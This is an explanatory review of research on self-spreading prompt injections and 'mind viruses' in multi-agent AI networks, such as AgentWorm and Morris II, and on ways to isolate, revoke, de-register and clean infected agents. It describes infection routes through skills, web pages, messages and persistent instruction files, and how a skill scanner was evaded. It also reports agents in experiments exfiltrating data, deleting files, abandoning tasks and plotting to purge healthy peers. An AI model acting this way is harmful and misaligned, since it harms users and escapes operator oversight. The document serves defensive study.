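# How malicious AI agents spread through multi-agent networks, and how they are de-registered and contained

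## Agents, registries and the ways an agent can be removed

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts through tools and messages. It can send email, edit files, run commands and buy things, and it often has a memory that outlasts a single conversation. People increasingly run agents in groups. A multi-agent network is any set of agents that can affect one another through messages, shared files, shared tools or add-ons. These links let agents divide up work, but they also let one harmful agent make its neighbours harmful, and those neighbours may then do the same to theirs. Operators respond by finding the agent, disconnecting or repairing it, and removing it from any directory that lists it.

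Suppose a small firm has six office agents. One reads the incoming mail, and the other five handle the calendar, purchasing, invoices, customer support and records. On Monday morning, the mail agent starts telling the others to copy every customer file to an outside address and to pass the instruction on. By the afternoon, the calendar and invoice agents are following it. The firm's administrator notices the outgoing files, works out that the mail agent was the first to send the instruction, and wants to remove that agent.

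The firm is imaginary. Its nearest laboratory counterpart is an experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which six coding agents worked on one shared test computer for 30 turns each. The researchers wrote an ideology and a drive to spread it into one agent's opening instructions, and gave that agent no tool except direct messages. The other five could also read and write files, run commands and keep a memory file that survived a wipe of their working text. With several of the language models tested, the ideology reached the other agents' memory files. It rarely did so when the first agent could message only one other agent and depended on that agent to reach the rest.

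### What an agent is made of

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break live agents, uses the word for a system that runs on a language model and can plan and act toward a goal over many rounds. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separately defines an agent instance as one running copy, working for one user, with its own history, tools and memory, much as a process is one running copy of a computer program. This distinction matters for removal because the six office agents may all run on the same model from the same company, and the administrator wants to remove only one instance.

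Much of the recent research uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps a folder of plain text files that the framework loads into the model's instructions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts these files by role: some hold the agent's identity (its persona, owner and operating rules), one holds what it has learned, and another folder holds its skills, which are add-ons that give it new abilities.

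A persistent file is one that the agent can rewrite and that is loaded into its instructions at each new session. A session is a single conversation, and when it ends, the model's working text disappears but the persistent files remain. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can edit all of these files during a conversation, including its own operating instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework loads every file with the same level of trust and does not verify its integrity.

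### How one agent affects another

The simplest route is a direct message, which puts the mail agent's words into the calendar agent's working text. Shared memory and files work with a delay. The mail agent can leave a note in a common folder on Monday and the purchasing agent can read it on Thursday, when the mail agent may no longer exist. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, that agents also forward, summarise and store each other's messages, so a single message can travel well beyond the agent that first received it. If the message leads a receiver to write the new rule into its own persistent file, the rule returns every session without the sender having to repeat it.

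Tools affect an agent through the text they return, so an agent that can alter a web page or a database entry can influence every agent that looks it up. Skills can also run code. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a skill as a short instruction file, installed from a public marketplace, that the agent reads on first use and that may come with helper scripts or compiled code. *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports that those scripts run directly on the host computer and that no language model inspects them first. The support agent might therefore refuse the rule when it arrives as a message but still install a skill that carries it out.

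Useful influence also spreads through the same routes. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent named Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was trying the same pattern of requests on both of them, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. If an administrator cuts the links between agents, they can no longer send each other such warnings.

### Why a peer's text can pass for an order

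The invoice agent's model receives its owner's instructions and the mail agent's message as one stream of text. Developers label each part of the stream as system instructions, a user's request or tool output, and they train models to rank these types of text by priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out one such ranking, the Chain of Command, for deciding which instructions apply.

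A model learns the ranking, but no underlying mechanism enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, which can keep commands and stored data apart so that stored text never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds privileges and an outsider can persuade it to use them on the outsider's behalf. The attack is usually called prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI finds that the most effective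 real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people into doing what they want.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source each piece of text registered as. They then relabelled a whole conversation about gardening as user text. Style overrode the label, and passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning at 85%, the same figure as under the correct labels. The measure also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

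Models refuse many injected commands. In one test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. They attribute such resistance to training on familiar attacks, which leaves a model exposed to unfamiliar ones, and they cite human testers who routinely get past the defenses of models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Networks add a further difficulty because the owner wants the agents to act on each other's messages. If the invoice agent ignored everything the mail agent sent, no invoices would go out. The sender's name is little help, because a displayed identity doesn't prove authority.

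### Malicious, compromised and infected agents

A malicious agent is one that somebody who means harm has set up or controlled from the start. The firm's mail agent would be malicious if its supplier had built it to steal files. If it had worked as intended until a stranger's email subverted it on Monday, it would be a compromised agent. The calendar agent is an infected agent, because it also worked as intended until it took the rule from the mail agent, and it now passes that rule on.

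The remedy depends on which of these the administrator is facing. A malicious agent has no healthy state to restore, so the firm has to replace it and should also look at the supplier, who can send another. The compromised agent was healthy on Sunday, and restoring it to that state works if the administrator also closes the route the email came in by. Restoring the calendar agent works only if its neighbours stop sending it the rule, and somebody still has to check where it sent the rule. If the administrator discarded every agent that repeats the rule, the firm would lose three of its six agents, at least two of which needed only a repair.

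Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, turn part of this distinction into a formal definition. Write $V_{atk}$ for the set of attack agents and $R_i^{(k)}$ for the reply of agent $i$ in round $k$, and let a judge $J$ return 1 for a sound reply and 0 when the attack has succeeded. The infected agents in round $k$ are then

$$I_k = \{\, i \notin V_{atk} : J(R_i^{(0)}) = 1 \ \text{and}\ J(R_i^{(k)}) = 0 \,\}$$

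that is, agents outside the attacker's direct control whose replies were sound at the start and no longer are. Their "attack agents" cover both malicious and compromised ones, since the attacker may have tampered with an honest agent's instructions, memory or tools. The formula also looks only at an agent's own replies. Whether infected agents spread the harm further was a matter for experiment.

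In that experiment, the team let attack agents act for one round and compared three arrangements: no defence, a defence against attack agents only, and a defence against both attack and infected agents. By the third round, leaving infected agents untreated had raised attack success by 11% in an attack on memory and by 30% in an attack through tools, compared with treating both groups. The team's system therefore replaces an attack agent with a copy of a benign one, but keeps an infected agent in place and uses a language model to remove harmful content from its replies.

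### Five measures compared

A registry is a directory that records which agents exist, who is responsible for them, and how to reach and verify them. A credential is a certificate or token that an agent uses to prove who it is or what it may do. The administrator's options for removing an agent differ in whether the agent still runs, whether others can find it, whether it can prove its identity, and whether messages can reach it.

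| Measure | Still runs? | Can others find it? | Can it prove its identity? | Can messages reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: cutting the agent's communication links | Often yes | Yes | Yes | Not over the cut links |
| Suspension: a reversible block that keeps the registration | Usually paused | Yes | Its credential stays valid unless someone revokes it | They wait, or bounce, until the block ends |
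| Revocation: declaring a credential invalid before it expires | Yes | Yes | Not to anyone who checks | Yes |
| De-registration: removing the registry entry or marking it as retired | Yes, unless the platform also stops it | Not through the registry | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it | Yes, from anyone who kept the address |
| Cleaning: restoring a healthy state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including from whoever infected it |

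None of the five measures necessarily ends the agent's program, which has to be terminated separately. OpenClaw, for example, by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, whether or not anyone has written to it. If the administrator only isolates the mail agent, it keeps acting on every file and account it can reach. Revoking its credential affects only those who check the credential's status, and removing its registry entry affects only those who consult the registry before replying.

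Here, "isolation" means cutting a particular agent's links. Jing and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a separation of user input, tools, execution and messages between agents that is built in from the start.

### De-registration as housekeeping

Agent registries are older than language-model agents. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva non-profit with 56 corporate and university members, was writing standards so that software agents from different makers could work together. Its agent management specification (FIPA, 2001) requires two registries on every platform. The agent management system, likened to the white pages, lists every agent on the platform, and an agent must register there to get a valid identifier. The directory facilitator is like the yellow pages, where agents advertise services. Both have functions to register, deregister,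 modify and search for entries.

Deregistering from the yellow pages had a much smaller effect than deregistering from the white pages. When an agent left the yellow pages, the directory only stopped passing on information about it, because the directory had no control over any agent's life cycle. Registration in the white pages gave an agent the right to use the platform's message transport, and deregistering there ended the agent's life on the platform. The platform could then give its old name to another agent. Reusing names keeps a directory tidy but would be a poor choice for a security system, because the new agent would inherit whatever trust others had placed in the name.

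FIPA had separate commands for stopping an agent's execution. An agent could ignore "quit" but not "destroy", which only the management system could issue. "Suspend" paused the agent while the transport held or forwarded its messages. The standard still allowed agents to exchange messages directly by any other means they had.

In practice, registration mostly kept records current as programs started, moved and stopped. JADE, a Java platform that follows the FIPA model, registers an agent as it starts up and deregisters it just after it shuts down, so programmers seldom call these functions themselves. *FIPA-based Interoperable Agent Mobility Proposal* (Cucurull, Martí and colleagues, 2007) proposes a scheme for moving agents between platforms in which the agent registers at its destination and the old platform then kills the original.

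Recent designs also use de-registration as a security measure. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a white paper proposing networks built around agents, places de-registration and revocation in one registry service, whose uses include removing or suspending compromised agents. A separate set of security controls handles restricting an agent's privileges, isolating it, suspending its execution and ending its collaboration with others.

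### Removal and repair are separate tasks

Removing an agent is a separate task from stopping what it started. In their catalogue of agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues list revocable certification under attributing actions to agents, and list "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions, under responding to harm.

Suppose the administrator de-registers the mail agent on Monday evening, revokes its credential and shuts the program down. On Tuesday morning the calendar agent starts a new session and loads the rule from its persistent file. The note is still in the common folder, where the purchasing agent has yet to read it. The customer files sent out on Monday are still at the outside address. To deal with the rule and the note, the administrator has to learn which agents read what, and which of them saved it. Jing and colleagues judge that shared memory and the pattern of links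 between agents make rollback much harder than in a single-agent system.

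## Spread through messages, stored files and add-ons

On Monday, the calendar agent received text from a peer and wrote it to a persistent file. By Tuesday morning, a new session had started and the framework had loaded the file as part of the agent's own instructions. The agent now treats the text as a standing order and passes it to neighbouring agents, where the infection cycle begins again.

Writing the text to the file is the step that matters most for removal. The administrator can keep the calendar agent healthy by disconnecting the mail agent before the write, but disconnecting it afterward leaves the calendar agent infected, because the calendar agent's own file now supplies the rule.

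A false record in an agent's memory may cause harm only weeks after it is stored. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory when the agent reads it during a routine web search. The agent's behaviour changes weeks later in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Planting such a record can be easy. In MINJA, a 2025 attack that the survey cites, an attacker who could only send the agent queries got false records into its memory with 98.2% success. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions, so a good benchmark score is little evidence that a model can resist them.

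### Two early demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, the first well-known example of a prompt that copies itself between AI systems. They named it after the 1988 Morris worm, which spread across the early internet. The catalogue PromptRiskDB lists it as a research exercise of March 2024. Morris II targeted email assistants that save incoming mail in a database and look up related messages when drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved the planted email, its model copied the text into the reply, which the recipient's assistant saved in its database. Zhang and colleagues point out that Morris II ran on simplified assistants and never gained lasting control of them. It stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the planted email.

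Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the idea to groups of agents working together on a task. Their malicious prompt copied itself from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages. They also proposed tagging messages that came from other agents, which reduced the spread when they combined it with other safeguards.

### How the AgentWorm experiment worked

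AgentWorm, which first circulated as ClawWorm, also writes to a persistent file and targets software that people use. Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one isolated computer. Each agent had its own files, and the only link between them was a relay that imitated a chat channel. The team infected one agent by editing its operating instructions and did not intervene again. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversational turns, to get a second agent to adopt the malicious text.

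It could do this in three ways. On the web route, it posted a link, and the second agent fetched the page and copied the contents into its own instructions. On the skill route, it recommended an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace whose setup steps made the same change. On the direct route, it sent the text as a message, asked the second agent to adopt it, and checked the copy for errors.

The text in the victim's file had two parts. One made the agent carry out the attacker's task at the start of every session, and the other made it pass the text on during ordinary chat. The researchers tried three tasks: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its computing resources, and fetching orders from an address the attacker controls. The last task lets an attacker change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

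A trial counted as a success only if the text was in the victim's file, the task ran after a restart and left a trace on the disk, and the agent included the text in its answer to a routine prompt in a new chat. The last condition tests whether an infected agent sends out a copy, but not whether another agent accepts it. The team tested that separately with chains of agents. They ran 50 trials of each combination of three routes, three tasks and five models, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

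### Success by route and by model

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The skill route was the most successful overall, and the gap was widest for models that resisted the other two. GLM-5 usually failed to complete the cycle when the change came from a web page or a peer's message, but it did so in 90% of trials when the same change was a setup step for an add-on. Resistance to suspicious messages evidently does not carry over to installation instructions. The 82% may still somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers scripted the pre-installed skill packages, and a real owner might never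 allow the installation.

The models also failed for different reasons. Kimi-K2.5 often actively resisted, while the failures of Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came mostly from mechanical errors in parsing their output. The rates for those two models therefore probably understate how readily they comply.

In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the route affected success more than the task did, but some models clearly resisted some tasks. Across all models and routes, the reconnaissance task succeeded in 69% of trials and the remote-orders task in 57%. For GLM-5 on the direct route, the figures were 62% and 16%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that success depended entirely on the route.

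Repetition alone could explain why success rates rose with more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a success rate of 54% on the first attempt and 78% after up to three, and Kimi-K2.5 went from 22% to 40%. The researchers take this as evidence that persistent conversation wears down a model's safeguards. But if each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed $1 - (1 - 0.54)^3 \approx 90\%$ of the time, more than the measured 78%. Under either explanation, a defender can't assume that an agent that refuses once will refuse the next time.

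### Restarts and chains of agents

To see how long an infection lasts, the team restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials. In all 90, the text was still in the file after the fifth restart. On average, the agents carried out the attacker's task at 78% of restarts after infection by direct message and 90% after infection by skill. No agent removed the text by itself, so somebody else has to clean the file. Zhang and colleagues call the backdoor permanent, though five restarts are too few to establish that.

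The chain tests added a second, third and later agents to the path, up to a limit of five hops, and ran 30 chains for each route. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. If a chain reached a given hop, the chance that the hop succeeded was 96% for skills, 86% for web pages and 74% for direct messages.

The difference comes from how the text is copied. A skill package or a web page is a fixed file, so the fifth agent reads exactly what the first one read. To pass the text on in a direct message, each infected agent's model has to generate it again, and models paraphrase. Over several hops, the instructions became vaguer, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. The sender's check for copying errors did not prevent this.

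Web and skill infections copy their text exactly, but every copy depends on one page or one marketplace listing. A defender who took that down would stop new infections through it, though agents that already hold the text in their files would stay infected. Direct messages have no central point to take down, and because their wording varies, a filter that searches for an exact string will miss many of the copies. However, these message chains tend to die out without intervention.

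### Asymptomatic carriers

An agent can pass the text on without carrying out the attacker's task. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". This happens because the two parts of the text work independently, so a safeguard that stops the startup task does not stop the chat rule.

Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest example. The text got into its file in 65% of trials, but the task ran in only 48%, because the model often refused the command when it read the file after a restart. It still passed the text on in 55% of trials. All three steps succeeded in 40%, so in 15% of trials the agent spread the text even though at least one other step failed, presumably the task in most cases. For the other four models, this figure is between 7% and 11%.

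Carriers are hard to detect by looking for the harm that infected agents do. If the calendar agent refuses to follow the rule to copy customer files but keeps recommending it to neighbouring agents, an administrator who searches the logs for outgoing files will miss the calendar agent.

### A weaker result on Hermes Agent

The team repeated the attack on Hermes Agent, a framework developed independently by the company Nous Research, to test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. The attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

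Attackers face two obstacles in Hermes that OpenClaw lacks. First, Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands at installation. The scanner blocked the original versions of all three tasks every time, but the researchers' rewritten versions passed with no warnings. The instruction to spread also passed in every trial, because it is ordinary prose and the scanner checks for command patterns. Second, Hermes reads only a short description of each skill at startup and opens the full text when a conversation calls for it, so an infected agent may not carry out the attacker's task for some time. However, Hermes is more exposed in one respect, because all sessions on a machine share a single personality file, and a successful change to it affects them all.

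The test supports the claim that the weakness comes from a shared design, but its scope was narrow. It used only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. It also left out the web route, because Hermes blocks addresses on a local network. That safeguard would not stop a malicious page on the public internet.

### What the defences stopped

The easiest defence is to write a security rule into the agent's own instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested rules that OpenClaw users had published, at three levels of strictness, on four of the models. Without any rule, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data, never as instructions, reduced it to 53%. The strictest version also told the agent not to change its own configuration files in response to instructions in a message, web page or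 skill. With that version, the attack still succeeded 37% of the time overall, and 50% of the time when it came through a skill.

These figures come from only 180 trials, 20 for each combination of route and rule, so the difference between 55% and 53% is a single trial. The fall to 37% is more substantial. When the strictest rule failed, it was usually because the rule and the malicious text were in the same file, and the model treated them as equally authoritative and followed the one with more specific steps.

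OpenClaw also has controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. One allows an agent to run only a short list of harmless commands, or blocks all commands. Another, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a temporary container that the framework discards when the session ends. The researchers measured each step of the cycle with these controls on.

| Control | Text written to file | Attacker's task ran | Text passed on | All three |
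|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows zero when commands are restricted, but only because the attacker's task could not run. The attacker's text still reached the file and spread at nearly the usual rate, since OpenClaw writes files through a separate function that the restriction does not cover. Most of the agents in this test became carriers. If the operator later relaxed the restriction, or the attacker chose a task that needs no command, these agents would cause harm without being infected again.

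The sandbox works because the agent's changes to its instructions never reach the real file. The result of zero therefore follows from the design and would hold for any model, unless an attacker escaped the container. The sandbox would also discard useful changes the agent makes to its instructions, which is a drawback for people who want an assistant that adapts to them.

Few OpenClaw users seem to turn on the sandbox or restrict commands. In April 2026 the team collected OpenClaw configuration files that users had made public on the code-sharing site GitHub, and could parse 82 of them. None switched on the sandbox, and three restricted commands. Another protection, requiring a login for access to the agent, appeared in 51 files, but it doesn't stop a message that arrives in a chat the agent has already joined. The sample is small and may not be typical. Only 14 of the files collected came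 from active deployments, and even for the 36 backup files, finding none with the sandbox on is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.7%.

Inconvenience may explain part of this. One user reported that approving commands by hand took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to an older version. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw switch the sandbox on by default, and that the marketplace check skills before publication and require signatures from publishers.

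### How far the AgentWorm figures carry over

The 63% figure comes from a laboratory setting with little other activity. The researchers expect slower spread and fewer successful hops in real channels, where other messages compete for the model's attention and a person may notice an agent asking others to rewrite their instructions. Platforms may also cut or filter long messages, and some owners change the default settings. The team's projection of an epidemic among 40,000 agents starts from the laboratory rates, so it may also overstate the spread.

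The study may also understate how effective the attack could be. It used fixed templates, and a different approach might work better on the models that resisted. The team did not test which features of the text made it effective, so the study does not show how much an attacker could improve it.

Four of the five models tested were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, so they were realistic choices for early 2026. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No model is specified for the restart and chain tests, but the study's default was Minimax-M2.5, which was the easiest to infect, so the longest chains probably came from that model.

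### OpenAI's self-copying injections

OpenAI found a related weakness in its own models and described it in a post on 25 September 2026, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June. The simpler attacks came from a model built in the style of GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI gave the attacker the extra goal, for this experiment, of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. OpenAI had therefore asked for injections that copy themselves.

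In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training appointment. The email contains an instruction that leads the assistant to include the whole email in its reply. The reply carries the instruction to the recipient, whose own assistant may read it. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, describes other versions that spread through files and comments in code. In one, a false system warning led an agent to delete work reports and then write the attack into a file.

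The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. A more elaborate attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. According to CBINEWS, GPT-5.5 itself found this attack while running in Codex, OpenAI's framework for coding agents. The attack led the target through a series of Slack messages, each taking it further from the user's request, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. All the attacks used simulated tools, and OpenAI reported no effect outside them. As Cross notes, the published examples show one agent copying the injection, but not a chain of agents doing so. They show that OpenAI's models can copy an injection, but AgentWorm is still better evidence of what happens over several hops.

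OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and it expects future models to resist such attacks better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. These tests did not measure spread, and their attacks differ from AgentWorm's, so the rates are not directly comparable with the 63% figure. They suggest, however, that a single copy would usually fail against such a model. Cross reports that outside commentators doubt that training alone will be enough, and lists controls outside the model, such as requiring human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk.

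The email example also shows a limit of the sandbox. AgentWorm needs to change a file on the agent's computer, but the email attack spreads through ordinary replies, which an email assistant must be able to send, and its lasting copy stays in the mail thread. 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* that such an attack may keep spreading after the operator has dealt with the misbehaving model. If the office mail agent had sent such replies, the administrator could fully restore the agent but would still have to find every copy in the recipients' mailboxes, many of them at other firms.

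## Spread by persuasion and gradual influence

An agent can also pick up a harmful goal through ordinary conversation. Suppose the mail agent tells the calendar agent, in a friendly message, that the firm's agents ought to serve a certain cause. The message contains no link, add-on or disguised command. After the two exchange a few more messages, the calendar agent writes the cause into its memory and raises it with the invoice agent. Nobody has exploited a software flaw. The messages went through the channel the firm set up for its agents, and anyone at the firm could have read them.

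Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal that spreads in this way a mind virus. An agent that adopts one starts acting in ways that pass it on. The virus's content is anything else it leads the agent to do, from praising whales to deleting files. The researchers tested mind viruses in a small team whose members keep talking to each other, and in a long chain of agents that meet once and then keep only what they saved from the conversation.

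### One malicious agent in a coding team

The team is the six-agent one described earlier, whose five healthy members take programming tasks from a shared queue. In the "fully connected" layout, the malicious agent can message all five. In the "separate" layout, it can message only one, so the ideology reaches the others only after at least two hops.

Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The harmful ones were the dominance of AI systems over people and the world dominance of one country, with versions for China, America and Germany. It is hard to predict which wording will spread, so the researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the malicious agent's instructions over about nine generations and kept the versions that spread best in trial runs. The results therefore describe messages tuned to spread, and an agent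 promoting the same ideology without this tuning would probably do worse.

To decide which agents were infected, the researchers warned each one at the end that its working text was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to write in its memory file. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, which meant that the file clearly advocated the ideology. The researchers had also tried judging the conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods too noisy.

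This strict test misses agents that act on an idea without writing it down. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, did not record the AI welfare ideology in memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to the model's limited ability.

### Why harmful ideas spread less well

In the fully connected layout, the benign ideologies generally spread on every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

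The likely reason is safety training. A harmful mind virus has to jailbreak every new agent, which means getting the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Defenses against jailbreaks therefore also protect against harmful mind viruses. However, the comparison is a little unfair to the attacker. The researchers tuned the harmful messages only on Gemini 3 Flash, because their attempts on Haiku 4.5 had always failed. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 faced messages tuned for a different model, so the failure on Haiku is better evidence of resistance.

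Even a harmless idea can divert a team from its work. In one run on Haiku 4.5, the malicious agent asked its colleagues a poetic question about their latest insights and tied it to whale culture. They answered in the same style. It then handed out whale-related work, and an initially healthy agent sent others a technical description of sperm whale clicks. The team ended up writing code to translate whale sounds and planning to contact whale researchers, which it couldn't do because it had no email.

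In the more worrying AI supremacy runs on Gemini, agents dropped their assigned tasks, wrote manifestos, changed a startup file so that the message would reappear, and wrote scripts that copied it into other files. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its test computer. The researchers saw no real-world harm, and the most dangerous actions were rare.

### Plots against healthy agents

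With both kinds of harmful ideology, infected agents on Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting or "purging" the agents that hadn't joined. In one exchange, an agent labelled a colleague hostile, called for its removal and named another agent to help lock it out of the code. In another, an agent treated a colleague's silence as disobedience. It proposed isolating that colleague and having the others ignore or overwrite everything the colleague sent except a declaration of agreement. It called the network "83% pure", which is five agents out of six.

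Some of these plots began with the malicious agent. Others arose between two agents that had started healthy, so disconnecting the malicious agent would not necessarily have ended them. The researchers counted trials in which agents plotted in messages, which is weaker evidence than a completed expulsion. But isolation is also one of the administrator's tools. If the firm let its agents isolate a colleague by majority vote, an infected majority could vote to isolate the last healthy agent.

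### A chain of agents with no shared past

In the coding team, the malicious agent did much of the spreading itself and could repeat its message for as long as the run lasted. The "virus chain" removes that advantage. Each agent has its own isolated computer and wakes up for a session with one other agent, and each gets ten turns. When the session ends, the conversation is lost and only the agent's files carry over.

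An empty memory file and a persistent file called the soul file were there from the start. By default, the soul file held OpenClaw's standard text, which gives general guidance on autonomy and on care with the user's data.

If every infected agent met several others, the number of conversations to simulate would soon become unmanageable. The researchers instead ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous one. The share of partners that became infected is an estimate of $p$, the chance of infection per meeting. If an infected agent meets $c$ healthy agents, it infects $cp$ of them on average, so the infection grows when

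$$cp > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > \frac{1}{p}.$$

### The content fades while the copying continues

Messages tuned for the coding team mostly did badly in the chain. AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and whale welfare rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three ideologies survived ten hops but lost most of their content. The researchers measured this by asking infected agents questions meant to draw the ideology out, such as a request for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated agents, and scoring the answers from 0 to 2.

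They then tuned new messages on the chain itself. Some of these kept their ideology mostly intact over many hops, while others lost it without a drop in infection rate. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a custom in which each agent takes the next one seriously and asks it to do the same. A claim that agents depend on American technology became a remark that they depend on the stability of Linux. A message about AI supremacy turned into one about keeping a "protocol" going until humans decided what it was for.

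Papadopoulos and colleagues give two causes. Instead of overwriting their soul file, agents often merged the new text with the helpful character already described there. Each agent also passed the idea on in its own words, which tended to make it shorter and more acceptable to the next agent. AgentWorm's direct messages weakened in a similar way and tended to die out, but there an infected agent had to keep carrying out the attacker's task, whereas in the ideology test an agent counted as infected if its files held anything likely to be passed on.

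Tuning produced messages that avoided the drift by telling each agent to copy the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its soul file with the whole message. Haiku 4.5 was harder to persuade, and the messages that worked on it persisted in extra files.

As with AgentWorm's direct messages, searching for the original wording would miss many later copies. The request to save something and pass it on is a more lasting sign because it persists when the wording changes.

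### Instructions against ordinary files

The researchers also built five mind viruses meant to make agents take specific actions. One had the agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, another secretly altered a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, a third deleted files from the user's home folder, and a fourth ran an installation script from an unknown source. These four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their messages presented the action as useful, for instance by describing the deletion as tidying up after a previous user. The fifth, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku and had only some success on Gemini.

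The place where an agent saved the message made a large difference to what happened at the next meeting.

| Where the message was | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Infected agent did not pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file, loaded as instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from agents that never tried to pass the message on. Agents with the message in an ordinary file often woke up, overlooked or dismissed it, and talked about something else. Among agents that did try, the success rates were closer, at about 71% for the soul file and 55% for other files. By the formula above, growth takes two meetings per infected agent at the soul file's overall rate of 55%, and six at the 17% rate for other files.

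The agents chose where to save the text, so the comparison is not controlled. Those that kept it out of the soul file may have been warier from the start. Even so, the result suggests that stopping agents from editing the file that holds their instructions would be a simple protection.

Because the action messages included instructions to copy them exactly, infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. Some agents changed the text anyway. In runs of 20 hops, with all files except the soul file wiped between meetings, a few of the altered versions infected new agents more often than the original did. Successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent, listing the agents that had carried it, and softening its commands. The test was small and artificial, but it shows that a message can become more infectious without an attacker revising it.

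### Differences between models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put an action message in its soul file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its soul file was blank. Both models treated self-copying as harmful, whatever the message asked for.

GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action messages as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. General ability therefore did not reliably predict resistance. The researchers tuned these messages on Haiku, so the measured rates may understate how easily other models can be infected. Sonnet is an exception, because the researchers also tuned messages against it directly, with a blank soul file, and still failed to infect it.

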